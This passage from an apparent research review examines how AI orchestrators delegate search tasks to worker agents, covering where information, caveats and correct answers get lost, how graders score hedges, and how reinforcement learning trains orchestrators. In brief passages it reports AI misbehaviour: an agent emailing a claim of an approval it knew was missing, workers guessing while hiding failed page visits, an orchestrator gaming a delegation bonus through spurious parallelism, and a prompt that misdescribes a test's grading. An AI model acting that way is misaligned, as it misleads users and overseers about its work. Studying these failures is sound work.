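It can happen with familiar facts, though, if the orchestrator reasons badly. *Think Big, Search Small* (Cai, Zhao and Li, 2026) describes a system that had to name the paternal grandmother of the 7th Earl of Eglinton. The orchestrator, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, asked a worker who the earl's mother was. The worker correctly named her, the orchestrator asked about her parents, and the final answer came from her side of the family instead of the father's. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the orchestrator and the same Qwen model as the worker, the system asked for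 the earl's father and answered correctly.

Subtasks can also fail because the request leaves out information, which *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) lists as a recurring failure in tests on business workflows. The worker then either asks for clarification or stalls, and both are easier to detect than a confident answer about the wrong song.

### Why added detail helps with familiar items

Telling the orchestrator to add nothing to the user's question would prevent these mistakes, but it would also keep the orchestrator from passing on useful knowledge. One of the older titles was *Sebring*, which is also the name of a city in Florida. The orchestrator told its worker that the author was Kristen Ashley, which helped the worker find the right book, published in 2016.

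Whether to add a detail depends on how likely it is to be right. Let a be that probability, g the increase in the worker's accuracy if the detail is right, and h the decrease if it is wrong. Adding the detail pays only if

a × g > (1 − a) × h.

When GPT-5 specified a medium under forced delegation, the proportion of these added details that were right (a) was 0.93 for older books and 0.06 for new ones. At 0.93, adding the detail helps on average unless a wrong detail does more than 13 times as much harm as a right one does good. At 0.06, a right detail would have to do nearly 16 times as much good as a wrong one does harm for adding it to help on average.

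The orchestrator therefore needs to identify the items it lacks information about. GPT-5 could do this to some extent, since it named authors much less often for new books. But it still specified other details, and these were usually wrong.

Research on search engines found a similar pattern before delegation became common. In *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries*, Abe, Takeoka and colleagues (2025) had models add words to search queries and measured how this changed the ranking of the top ten results, scored from 0 to 100. In one method, the model made up an answer and added it to the query. On real web queries with a keyword search engine, this raised the score by 4.0 points when the model (Llama 3 8B) knew the answer and lowered it by 1.1 when it didn't. Only rephrasing the query raised the score by 1.8 points when the model knew the answer and made no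 difference when it didn't.

Abe and colleagues attribute the harm mostly to wrong names, because search engines give names a lot of weight. When the model lacked the knowledge to answer, invented answers still helped with "how to" questions but not with "what" or "who" questions.

On another set of factual questions, the made-up answers helped, raising the score by 7.4 points even when the model didn't know the real answer and by 9.4 when it did. These models and search engines are also old. The closest result to the Lord Huron song concerns names with at least four meanings. Added words generally helped the search engine find pages on the most popular meaning, and helped less with the rarer ones. A novel from 2026 is bound to be a rare meaning for a model trained in 2024.

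Single agents also often guess first and search afterwards. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LiveBrowseComp*, traced the key information in each search query to where it first appeared. For every model they traced, more than half of the queries started from the model's own reasoning rather than from anything it had retrieved. When agents retrieved a document that supported the answer, they used it in the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

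Models also guess when they don't delegate. When they do delegate, the guess becomes an instruction, and the worker can't check it against the user's question because it has no copy of the question.

### What the reply leaves out

A worker's search can fail because a website refuses access (a "403" error) or because a page contains no usable text. In Stojanovska and colleagues' single-agent runs, 13% of page visits ended in a 403 error and 3% returned no usable text. Both problems were more common with delegation. The table shows how often the systems still answered correctly.

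| Problem on the item | Single agent | Forced delegation | Optional delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site refused access | 73% | 54% | 52% |
| Page without usable text | 60% | 50% | 45% |

A worker can try another site, as a single agent would, but it may open only three pages per call. If it gives up and guesses, it doesn't have to mention the blocked page in its reply. In the model, the failed search lowers w, and omitting the failure from the reply removes a chance of recovery.

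Hidden errors probably don't explain all of the 19-point gap after a refused visit. Agents may meet more blocked pages on harder items. GPT-5 and GPT-OSS also opened more pages when the facts were new, and both lost the most from delegation overall. Stojanovska and colleagues say only that lost visibility may contribute to the lower accuracy.

Replies can also lose their uncertainty. *EAIR* (2026), a study of multi-agent systems in business workflows, reports that when agents summarised information for each other, 137 of 146 summaries at the first handoff dropped a manager's expression of doubt. The scope of the information changed in no more than 3.3% of cases at any handoff. In one recorded run with five handoffs, an agent sent a final email claiming an approval that didn't exist, although it had earlier recognised that the approval was missing.

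That is nearly the reverse of the result with the books, where the scope often changed. This may be because these agents were passing on information they already had, while the orchestrator had to guess what a title alone referred to. Leaving out a doubt makes a guess look like a finding, though this does no harm if the claim is true.

Supporting evidence seems to be the most valuable part of a worker's report. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a system whose workers send the orchestrator a summary of their progress, a request, and the tool results that support it. Removing any one of these lowered the success rate on GAIA2, a test for agents, and removing the tool results lowered it most. Without them, the orchestrator had no good way to judge whether a report was reliable.

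### Correct replies that the orchestrator questions or requests again

An orchestrator can also discard a worker's correct answer. In one case, a GPT-OSS worker correctly reported that *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016. The orchestrator believed the year was 2022 and decided the worker was wrong, which is a failure of k.

Orchestrators questioned or rejected 2.6% of all replies about older items and 3.2% of those about new ones, but only 0.3% and 0.2% of the correct replies, so the replies they doubted were mostly incorrect. Rejecting correct replies therefore explains almost none of the nine-point gap after the cutoff.

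Orchestrators more often sent the same task out again, doing so after 6.6% of replies about older items and 8.6% of replies about new ones. The rates for correct replies were almost the same (6.4% and 8.8%), so repeated requests had almost nothing to do with whether the first reply was right. This fits the earlier point about evidence, since a bare number gives the orchestrator little reason to trust or doubt it.

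The models also differed in how they reacted. Claude and Qwen mostly expressed doubt, while GPT-5 and GPT-OSS rarely did so but often repeated their requests. On the older GDP figures, GPT-5 repeated up to 54% of its requests but still scored 0.98 with forced delegation. The repetition wasted calls there without lowering accuracy. It is a form of over-elaboration that lowers k only if the orchestrator replaces a right answer with a wrong one from the second worker. Stojanovska and colleagues don't report how often that happened.

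Workers wasted some of their searches by repeating them. Across all the systems with tools, 9% of follow-up searches changed nothing from the previous search except word order, formatting or synonyms. For example, GPT-OSS searched for "Turkey real GDP growth 2025" and then for "2025 real GDP growth Turkey". GPT-5's rate was 8% as a single agent and 19% with delegation. A worker has only two searches per call, so repeating the first uses up the second and lowers w.

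Orchestrators also occasionally put several items into one subtask. GPT-OSS did so most often, in 4.5% of its calls under optional delegation. In one case, a worker received at least five book titles and two searches, the same number of searches that other workers had for a single title.

### Two changes to the prompts

Stojanovska and colleagues tried to fix two of these problems with extra instructions. The first instruction, tested on books with Qwen and GPT-5, told agents not to repeat a search in different words. The share of repeated searches fell from 19.4% to 17.7% for Qwen and rose from 4.4% to 6.6% for GPT-5. Neither model searched less often overall, so the instruction had no useful effect.

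The second told workers to report the address of any page they couldn't open. The table gives accuracy on the new GDP figures before and after this change.

| Model | Single agent | Forced delegation | Optional delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.35 → 0.44 | 0.43 → 0.51 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.64 | 0.70 → 0.62 |

GPT-5 gained eight or nine points and GPT-OSS lost as many. With 30 prompts, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so all four changes could be noise. Even if GPT-5's gain is real, it recovers only a sixth of the loss from forced delegation.

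This is fairly good evidence that hidden errors were not the main cause of GPT-5's trouble with GDP. However, reporting that a page failed to open doesn't help much if the orchestrator can only send another worker with the same small budget.

Other simple rules have obvious drawbacks. An orchestrator that always accepted its worker's reply would have answered the question about *A Gathering of Shadows* correctly, but it would also accept the wrong year when a worker found a different book with the same title. Stojanovska and colleagues suggest better results may require training or a more selective way to pass on evidence and failures.

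### Search budgets and instructions

The two systems' search budgets were divided differently, which may explain part of the GDP result. The delegating system could run twice as many searches in total, but no worker had more than two. For four countries, the single agent had eight searches to divide as it liked. If three countries took one search each, it had five left for the fourth. A second worker on the same country got two more searches, but it started without knowing what the first had tried.

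Figures for different countries also tend to appear in the same source. A single agent that finds one table of growth figures for 2025 may be able to read all four answers from it, while four workers each have to find that table or something like it. The searches therefore overlap, even though no figure depends on another. The older GDP items suggest that the problem was finding new figures, not delegation as such. GPT-5 got only 38% of those items right from memory, but 98% with workers. Figures for 2019 have been on the web for years and are probably much easier to find in two searches.

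Giving each worker a larger budget would test this explanation, but Stojanovska and colleagues didn't do so. Their experiment can't separate the effects of splitting the context from those of splitting the budget.

The single agent was also instructed to search if it didn't know an answer, while the worker was discouraged from making unnecessary searches. A worker that wrongly believed it knew a fact might have been less likely to search than the single agent. The orchestrator had no guidance on preserving ambiguity or saying what it was unsure of. The results show how these models behave with simple instructions, and a carefully designed system might do better.

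### Different models in the two roles

Because each orchestrator worked with copies of itself, the study can't show whether better orchestrators or better workers would have helped more. Cai and colleagues varied the orchestrator and the workers separately, on five sets of questions about facts in a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. A third model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every final answer in the delegating systems, so differences between those systems didn't come from which model wrote the answer.

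Replacing a 1.7B orchestrator with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, while keeping the 1.7B worker, raised the share of exactly correct answers from 27.9% to 39.2%. Replacing the worker with DeepSeek as well raised it only to 41.8%. For short lookups, q seems to depend on model strength much more than w does.

Some of the 11-point gain may come from memorized facts. Cai and colleagues did not use DeepSeek to answer the questions because they might have been in its training data. But the answering model also received the subtasks, which could contain names the orchestrator had memorized. This would be the same advantage that GPT-5 had with older books.

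The same experiments also support delegation, which beat a single agent by 4.5 to 8.6 points with all six models. The fairest comparison is with Qwen3-32B, where the delegating system used no other model and the score rose from 31.4% to 36.9%. For the smaller models, part of the gain may come from a larger model writing the answer. Cai and colleagues excluded the 256 questions that the orchestrator answered without delegating. Their result is more favourable to delegation than the tie that Stojanovska and colleagues found on older facts, but they tested only old facts, so it doesn't show whether delegation helps with new ones.

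### Newer models

The four models Stojanovska and colleagues used date from 2025, and much stronger ones are now available. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from 2026 on 166 office tasks, with and without specialised workers. The tasks involve creating files and operating software as well as finding information, so the results are only a partial guide to question answering.

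| Model | Change in success rate with workers (points) | Tasks gained | Tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +10.2 | 26 | 9 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | +10.2 | 20 | 3 |
| GLM-5.3 | +4.2 | 16 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.0 | 11 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −4.2 | 15 | 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −21.7 | 9 | 45 |

Newer models still have the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol used workers on 93.5% of the tasks that the researchers marked as not needing them. Across all eight models, more than half of the tasks lost were lost because a worker's failed or unchecked result spread to the final product. Each worker could take up to 100 steps, so tight budgets like those in the GDP test probably don't explain the losses.

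Kimi K3 never called a worker in 13 of the 26 tasks it gained, so those improvements must have come from the different prompt or from chance. Qwen's gains are better evidence that delegation helps, since Ding and colleagues trace 14 of its 20 to delegation, half of them to workers that checked and repaired results. All the models ran in a harness from Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi K3, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at medium reasoning effort while Kimi K3 ran at its maximum. The ranking of the models may partly reflect these choices.

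*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) measures lost information more directly. In its test, an orchestrator learns what a business needs, and a worker writes the software. For some tasks, the software must read attached documents from a field with a particular name. The orchestrator knows the name, but the worker can learn it only from the orchestrator's messages.

In 29 of the 126 attempts at these tasks, the orchestrator never passed the name on. In one case, it wrote only that the document text was somewhere in the input. The worker guessed three other names, and the finished program never read the contract it was supposed to review.

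The losses depended strongly on the model. GPT-OSS-120B, which Stojanovska and colleagues also tested, lost the name in 8 of 18 attempts, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each lost it in 4. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost it. When Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 ran in harnesses where the same agent read the specification and wrote the code, none of them missed the field. The check covers only one exact name, and most of what an orchestrator might leave out is harder to count. But it suggests that the strongest models can now reliably pass on an explicit requirement. The question about *The Night We Met* instead requires the orchestrator to recognise that the medium is left open and to tell the worker so.

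## Do long answers and added caveats turn right findings into wrong answers?

An orchestrator can word its subtasks well, receive correct replies and still write an answer that a grader marks wrong. In the model of one delegated item, this lowers k, the chance that a correct reply reaches the final answer undamaged. This happens in recorded runs, and to single agents too. It is much less clear how much accuracy delegating systems lose this way, because few experiments test answer writing separately from research.

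### From several reports to one answer

The orchestrator has to merge reports from workers that weren't given the question. In the river example, suppose every reply is correct, but the Nile worker adds a warning that websites often confuse the river with its basin.

The orchestrator might copy every figure into a table without saying which river comes first. It might read the warning about websites as general doubt and answer "the Danube or the Nile". Or it might send out more workers to resolve it, then run out of steps or accept a wrong reply from the second round.

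Some of these are real errors and others are only errors of format. If a reader would come away with only the right answer but the reply still scores zero, the problem is the format or the grader. "The Danube or the Nile" is a real error, because the reader still doesn't know which river it is.

Final answers that go against the evidence seem to be a minority of coordination failures. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts failures in records of multi-agent runs, including debates with a moderator. Of 1,702 records with a coordination failure, 219 (13%) had a final step that gave the wrong answer despite useful signals from the agents. In 856 (50%), the group drifted or kept changing its position. These counts don't measure how often an orchestrator with search workers spoils an answer, but they suggest that most coordination failures start before the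 last step.

### Right answers with wrong ones attached

The best figures on correct answers spoiled by extra wrong ones come from *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark that Gottesman and colleagues used. *DeepSearchQA* sorts replies into four groups: fully correct, partially correct, fully incorrect, and correct with extraneous answers, which it calls the hedging failure. In one example, the reply to a question about who won the 1994 World Cup is "Brazil and Italy". In another, the capital of Australia is given as "Canberra or Sydney". In a list, the same failure might add Pluto to the eight planets.

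The table shows six of the ten systems tested. The last column, calculated from the other two columns, is the share of complete answers spoiled by incorrect additions.

| System | Fully correct | Complete, with wrong extras | Share spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 66.1% | 10.3% | 13% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 65.2% | 8.1% | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 59.4% | 6.6% | 10% |
| o3 Deep Research | 44.2% | 11.7% | 21% |
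| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.0% | 4.2% | 15% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.8% | 1.9% | 13% |

The weaker models have low figures in the middle column because they rarely found everything, so they had few complete answers to spoil. Across the ten systems, wrong extras spoiled between 10% and 21% of each system's complete answers. Without the wrong extras, Gemini Deep Research Agent would have been fully correct on 76.4% of questions.

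Not all of these extras are hedges. One question asked which botanists with papers in a certain library had never held a particular professorship. GPT-5 Pro found all the botanists but didn't remove those who had held it. That is a mistake about the criterion, but a score based only on the final answer can't distinguish it from a guess added for safety. The figures show that models spoil complete answers often enough to matter, but they don't compare systems with and without workers, so they don't show that delegation makes this more common. The models tested are also now well behind the best.

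How much a wrong extra item lowers a reply's score depends on the metric. If a reply lists all five right entities and one wrong one, its precision is 5/6 and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 score of 0.91, but it scores zero under the "fully correct" rule. *TaxoBench* (2026), which tests whether research agents can find the papers that experts cited, reports that three current agents raised their recall mainly by listing more papers, which lowered their precision.

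### What optimising an orchestrator changed

Gottesman and colleagues come closest to testing whether stricter answers help an orchestrator. In their method, MULTILOOP, a coding agent reads the records of a system's runs, looks for recurring failures and edits the harness, repeating this ten times. The systems ran on Gemini 3 Flash, and the coding agent on Gemini 3.1 Pro. For training, the researchers chose ten questions that none of the original systems could solve, then tested each system twice on the other 890.

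| System | Fully correct | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, search only | 58.35% | ±2.29 |
| Single agent, all tools | 68.69% | ±2.16 |
| Plain orchestrator | 67.27% | ±2.18 |
| Optimised single agent | 65.54% | ±2.21 |
| Optimised orchestrator | 71.88% | ±2.09 |
| Orchestrator, only prompts optimised | 64.62% | ±2.22 |

The plain orchestrator and the single agent with the same tools were effectively tied. Optimisation raised the orchestrator's score by 4.6 points, which put it 3.2 points above the best single agent. Optimisation lowered the single agent's score because one edit, which cut tool outputs off at 30,000 characters, did not carry over to the test questions. The winning orchestrator therefore beat a single agent that optimisation had not improved.

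The interval for the optimised orchestrator (69.8% to 74.0%) overlaps the one for the single agent (66.5% to 70.9%). Both intervals are probably too narrow, because their widths assume 1,780 independent answers. The test had 890 questions answered twice, and a question that is hard in one run is usually hard in the next. However, the two systems answered the same questions, so comparing them question by question could give a more precise result. The optimised orchestrator's advantage over the single agent is likely but not certain. Its gain over the plain orchestrator is better supported.

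The optimised orchestrator also did more work. It started 14.0 workers per question instead of 10.9, and their steps rose from 152 to 250, which brought the cost per question from $4.25 to $7.15. Gottesman and colleagues acknowledge that extra computation may explain part of the gain, and they leave an equal-budget comparison to future work.

To describe what went wrong, they read eleven runs in which optimisation had changed the answer from fully incorrect to fully correct or the reverse. They arrived at seven types of failure:

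- bad orchestration, such as vague subtasks, redundant workers, parallel subtasks that depend on each other, or checking without end;
- ineffective tool use, such as opening a PDF with the tool for web pages;
- retrieval scope drift, where an agent loses one of the question's constraints;
- criterion mismatch, where it applies the wrong definition or year to a suitable source;
- tool output misreading, where it takes the wrong value from the right page;
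- retrieval dependency errors, where it fails to connect correct results from different sources or workers;
- final answer composition, where it writes tables, caveats and explanations when the question needs a short answer.

They then counted how many of the ten training questions showed each type of failure. In the plain orchestrator, the most common were bad orchestration, ineffective tool use and errors in composing the final answer. In the best version, composition errors, dependency errors and scope drift were less common, but orchestration and tool errors were not. The ten questions were all chosen for being hard, and with so few, a single question changes a failure type's share by ten percentage points. A run can also contain several types of failure, so the counts don't show which one made the answer wrong.

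### How much did the shorter answers help?

The coding agent dealt with long answers by adding an instruction to the orchestrator's prompt to output only the requested answer, with no introductory phrases and with lists separated by commas. The instruction warned that any extra text "will cause the test to FAIL". Gottesman and colleagues credit this kind of instruction, together with improvements to a new tool for downloading files, for the rise to 71.88%. Since the two came together, we can't tell from the score how much each contributed.

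Their reading of individual runs favours the tool. Nine of the eleven runs went from fully incorrect to fully correct. In six of these, the workers now downloaded data and processed it with code. In the other three, the orchestrator now did dependent steps in order. For example, it found out which battery chemistry a Toyota model used before searching for a part for the matching car, instead of guessing the car. They attribute none of the nine improvements to a shorter answer.

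However, that sample would miss many format errors. A list with every correct entity and a few extras is not "fully incorrect", so the eleven would not include a run in which shorter writing removed the extras.

Gupta and colleagues instruct the grading model to look for each expected answer, accept different wording, and list any answers that are not in the reference set. Their instructions don't mention penalising explanations, so the warning in the orchestrator's prompt doesn't accurately describe the test. A long reply is still risky, because the grading model may count a rejected candidate in a table as part of the answer. In that case, cutting the table would recover the point without any better research.

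Some users ask for a short answer. In one DeepSearchQA prompt, the user asks for a comma-separated list of countries and no additional text. A page of explanation would disappoint that user even if the grader accepted it.

Regrading the plain orchestrator's saved replies, with each trimmed to the entities it gives as its answer, could show how much of the 4.6 points was due to format. Gottesman and colleagues don't report such a test. The system in which only the prompts were optimised scored below the plain orchestrator, but this doesn't isolate the effect of format, because its workers also behaved differently, with 46% of them hitting the 30-step limit, compared with 19% before.

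### Checking after the answer has appeared

In the remaining two of the eleven runs, optimisation turned a right answer into a wrong one because the orchestrator got stuck in long rounds of verification. One question asked which of the species that once lived in Spain and are classed as extinct on the IUCN Red List of threatened species had been seen most recently. The plain system compared the dates for several candidates and chose a freshwater snail, *Islamia ateni*. The optimised orchestrator also found the right answer, but it kept starting workers to look for obscure species it might have missed. Proving that no such species exists is very hard, so the search had no clear stopping point.

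Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but research on single models has studied the same behaviour. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) examines what happens after a model's reasoning first reaches the correct answer. Overthinking is "verbose" if the model carries on and ends with the same answer, and "harmful" if it ends with a wrong one. Reducing the verbose kind did not reduce the harmful kind. If the same holds for orchestrators, limiting the number of steps would save money but not necessarily prevent wrong answers. The repeated requests that Stojanovska and colleagues recorded for GPT-5 on older GDP figures look verbose in this sense.

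Training may encourage models to keep checking after they reach the correct answer. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, raised accuracy but also increased the number of words associated with checking, both before and after the correct answer first appeared. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) found that most open-weight reasoning models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B, kept verifying answers that were already correct.

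Whether another check is worthwhile depends on how likely the current answer is to be right. Let p be that probability, r the chance that the check repairs a wrong answer, and b the chance that it breaks a right one. The check raises accuracy only if

(1 − p) × r > p × b.

When p is 0.5, the check has to be more likely to repair a wrong answer than to break a right one, and when p is 0.9, more than nine times as likely.

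### An early experiment with layers of checkers

Mukkapati (2025) named this problem in an undergraduate thesis at Ohio State University, *The Over-Complication Anomaly*. Mukkapati built a system on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model that is now of historical interest only. Agents could split a task into at most three subtasks, and split those again, down to four levels. One checker then looked for mistakes in each result, and another judged whether the whole was coherent. If either found a problem, an agent had to redo the work. The system made about 2.5 million model calls to answer 14,725 questions, or roughly 170 per question.

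| Test | Model alone | With splitting and checkers |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 86.2% | 90.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder questions in many subjects) | 67.3% | 74.6% |
| MMLU (questions in 57 subjects) | 81.0% | 68.8% |

According to Mukkapati, many MMLU questions only require recalling a fact, so the system split questions that needed no splitting and its checkers found fault with correct answers. The prompts make this plausible. The one for splitting tasks addressed the model as an expert programmer and gave writing a Python function as an example of a good subtask. The loss of 12.2 points means the system got wrong at least 15% of the questions that the model alone would have got right.

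But Mukkapati inferred the cause from the scores and did not count the objections to correct answers. The system also did better on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, although MMLU-Pro is the harder test and the model alone scored 14 points lower on it. Over-complication doesn't obviously explain this. A fault in how the program read or marked the MMLU answers could, and part of the loss would then be a formatting error. Mukkapati also ran the system only once and took the scores for the model alone from published figures, not from a matching run. The thesis is an early warning that needless checking may lower accuracy, but its evidence is weak.

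### Do warnings from workers pile up?

There is even less evidence on added caveats. A direct test would give an orchestrator the same correct replies with and without unnecessary warnings, then compare its final answers. No one appears to have published such a test for question answering. The closest experiment is by Stojanovska and colleagues, who told workers to report failed page visits and got inconclusive results.

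*OpenAI single-agent LLM architecture reduces computational overhead relative to multi-agent orchestration* (Sanabria, 2026) shows more directly how warnings accumulate, using simulated decisions for a Mars rover. Sanabria's program generated 100 scenarios describing the terrain, the rover's condition and its mission. For each scenario, a system had to list the hazards and choose whether the rover should proceed, pause, take another route or wait for human review. In the multi-agent version, four workers reported on telemetry, terrain, risk and mission planning, and an orchestrator made the decision.

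The orchestrator also saw the full scenario, so it had everything the single agent had, plus four reports. Any loss of accuracy therefore can't be due to information lost in a handoff. The table gives averages over five runs of each scenario.

| Measure | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with workers | GPT-5.5 alone | GPT-5.5 with workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct action | 81.0% | 73.4% | 97.4% | 93.4% |
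| Share of expected hazards listed | 14% | 21% | 12% | 13% |
| Plausible extra hazards per answer | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Unsupported hazards per answer | 0.2 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 2.5 |

The lists of hazards grew. The number of hazards outside the expected list rose from 1.5 to 5.5 per answer with GPT-4o and from 3.8 to 6.1 with GPT-5.5. Sanabria compares the orchestrator to a union operator, which keeps everything any worker raised. An orchestrator that required evidence for each hazard, or agreement between workers, might keep fewer, but Sanabria did not test one.

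The longer lists did not make the decisions more cautious. Sanabria had expected the multi-agent system's mistakes to lean towards pausing the rover, but the data did not support this. Both models chose the correct action less often with workers, but neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (adjusted p = 0.087 for GPT-4o and 0.238 for GPT-5.5). Removing the risk worker raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 75.8%, which is consistent with the worker's warnings doing harm, but this difference could also be chance (p = 0.104).

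The hazard counts need some caution because the program matched hazards by their wording. It counted a hazard as unsupported if it shared no keyword with the scenario, so a sensible warning in different words would count as a false one. GPT-5.5 on its own chose the right action 97% of the time but, by this measure, listed only 12% of the expected hazards. The counts are better evidence that the lists grew than that they got worse. The study also involved no searching. Four workers plus an orchestrator used about five times as many tokens as one agent.

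In the rover study, cautious workers' warnings pile up in the final text, but there is no good evidence that they change the decision. In the business workflows in *EAIR*, by contrast, agents nearly always dropped a manager's doubt from their summaries. The instructions probably explain much of the difference, since the rover system had to list hazards, whereas the business agents were only summarising.

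### When the caveat belongs in the answer

Removing every caveat would cause a different kind of failure. *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold* (Chen and Arifuzzaman) describes an agent that has to calculate monthly returns for the S&P 500. The file of member companies has one row per date, with all the ticker symbols in a single field. An agent that reads only the first symbol in each row will produce a normal-looking table that tracks one company. The code doesn't crash, so the user may rely on the table for weeks.

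Their benchmark, DiscRun-Bench, tests whether agents warn users about such hazards while preparing data. Its ten groups of tasks include hazards such as mixed units, missing sources and lists that leave out companies that have since failed. A program checks the data against reference values and separately searches the written answer for the relevant warnings. An agent passes only if the data are right and the warning is there, and gets a partial result if it meets only one of these conditions.

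Agents can often give these warnings if something prompts them to. Chen and Arifuzzaman ran Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without a fixed cycle of planning, working, checking and correcting. With the cycle, the share of required caveats that its answers included rose from 0.74 to 0.90, and its average task score rose from 0.71 to 0.90. Planning before the work began accounted for the largest share of the gain in score, 57%, while checking the answer afterwards and trying again contributed about 6%. This fits the other evidence that late checks do little to improve accuracy, although the study tested a single agent working on files.

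The same experiment shows that a formatting error can easily be mistaken for a lack of ability. In 22 of 147 runs without the cycle, Haiku wrapped its submission in an extra layer of formatting, and the program rejected it as invalid. More tolerant software could read these answers. But when Chen and Arifuzzaman re-marked the recoverable failed submissions from a later set of runs, only about half were acceptable, and the rest had errors of substance as well as format.

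DiscRun-Bench doesn't penalize excessive caveats, which is the opposite weakness to a test that accepts only a name. Its caveat score is the share of real hazards that the answer mentions, so an agent that warned about everything would score well. The rover study would count most of those warnings as false. A fair measure of caveats needs to count both the real hazards mentioned and the false warnings, just as a fair measure of lists needs both recall and precision.

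### Marking a hedge under different rules

Whether a hedge costs anything depends on the rule. Suppose that on questions like the one about rivers, an orchestrator's first choice is right 70% of the time and its second choice 20% of the time. In the remaining 10%, neither is right. It can reply in four ways:

- a confident answer: "The Danube", with a source;
- an answer with a caveat: "The Danube. The figure of eleven often given for the Nile refers to its basin", with a source;
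- a hedge: "The Danube or the Nile, depending on how one counts", with a source;
- an abstention that names the sources it consulted and explains why they didn't settle the matter.

Under exact match, a reply gets one point if it names only the right answer and zero otherwise. A model does the matching here, so the reply can also include an explanation. A penalty rule gives one point for a right answer, deducts points for a wrong one, and gives zero if the reply abstains or offers two answers. The report rubric has four points: two for the right river (one if the reply also names another), one for sources, and one for discussing the limits of the evidence. The table shows the average score for each reply.

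| Reply | Exact match | Wrong answer costs 1 | Wrong answer costs 3 | Report rubric, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident answer | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 2.4 |
| Answer with a caveat | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 3.4 |
| Hedge between two rivers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.9 |
| Abstention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

Under exact match, the orchestrator loses nothing by guessing, so it should always commit to one river. If a wrong answer loses c points, committing raises the expected score only when the first choice is right with a probability above c/(1 + c). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3, so a first choice that is right 70% of the time is worth giving under the first penalty but not the second. Under the rubric, the hedged answer scores higher than the confident one. A system tuned to write well-rated reports could therefore learn a style that scores zero on a test of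 short facts, even with the same findings.

The answer with a caveat does at least as well as the confident one in every column. It would do worse only if a program compared the text letter by letter, which would be a formatting error. The reply names only one river, and its caveat explains a figure that might otherwise mislead the reader.

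## Can models learn to delegate well, and will they still need to?

Developers shape a model's answer style by what they reward in training, and they may be able to shape how it delegates too. Later orchestrators may stop adding wrong details and repeating requests if current ones do so only for lack of training, but if the failures come from the design of the system, training can only partly fix them. Single agents are also improving, so by the time models learn to delegate well, delegation may no longer help enough to be worth using.

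### Epoch AI's forecast

In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* made the case for training. Developers then coordinated agents mainly through prompts. The prompt for Anthropic's research system, for example, fixed the agents' roles and specified how many workers to start. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, expected training to make such prompts unnecessary, as it had with "let's think step by step", a phrase users once added to get better reasoning out of GPT-4. AI companies had the computation to let model instances practise together, and an agent that has seen the task can better choose how to divide it than a programmer writing rules in advance.

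Epoch AI acknowledged that some customers would not pay for the extra tokens, and that the gains are large only when subtasks need little shared context. It thought most economically relevant tasks met this condition, and that within a year or two major labs might announce models trained to coordinate.

The first announcement came less than six months later, in *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from Moonshot AI. It describes an "agent swarm" whose orchestrator learned to delegate by reinforcement learning. A survey from May 2026, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), found no other industrial system in its pool that explicitly disclosed such training, though other companies may do it without saying so.

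The newer systems also still depend on detailed prompt instructions about when to delegate and what a subtask should contain. In October 2026, Anthropic advised moving many subagents' work into one agent, an approach that Epoch AI did not discuss.

### How reinforcement learning trains an orchestrator

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. An orchestrator's choices include whether to start workers, how many, and what to write in each subtask.

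The score for a final answer is hard to learn from because it depends on every agent's work. In the model of one delegated item, it reflects only the product q × w × k, so a wrong answer doesn't show which of the three failed. Working out how much each choice contributed is called credit assignment. It gets harder if the workers are learning too, since the same subtask may get a different reply later in training.

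Moonshot avoids part of this problem by using frozen earlier versions of the model as workers. Only the orchestrator learns, and training treats a worker's reply like a search result, so changes in the score mostly reflect the orchestrator's choices. Moonshot starts with small workers to save computation and later switches to larger ones. The drawback is that the workers don't learn to write better replies, and the orchestrator may adapt to the weaknesses of these particular workers.

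The reward has three parts:

reward = λ₁ × (starting workers) + λ₂ × (share of subtasks finished) + (quality of the result).

The first part prevents what Moonshot calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator stops delegating. Suppose that early in training a model gets 50% of some broad questions right alone and 40% with workers, because it still writes poor subtasks. If only the result counted, training would push it to work alone before it had learned to delegate well. A bonus of 0.2 for starting workers makes the average reward 0.6 with workers and 0.5 without, so the model keeps practising delegation. If practice raises its accuracy with workers to 60%, training will still favour delegation after the bonus is removed.

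The orchestrator can exploit a bonus for starting workers by starting many of them without dividing the task in any useful way, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. The second part of the reward, given for subtasks that workers finish, discourages this but doesn't fully prevent it, because workers can easily finish trivial subtasks. Moonshot gradually lowers λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so by the end the reward depends only on the quality of the result.

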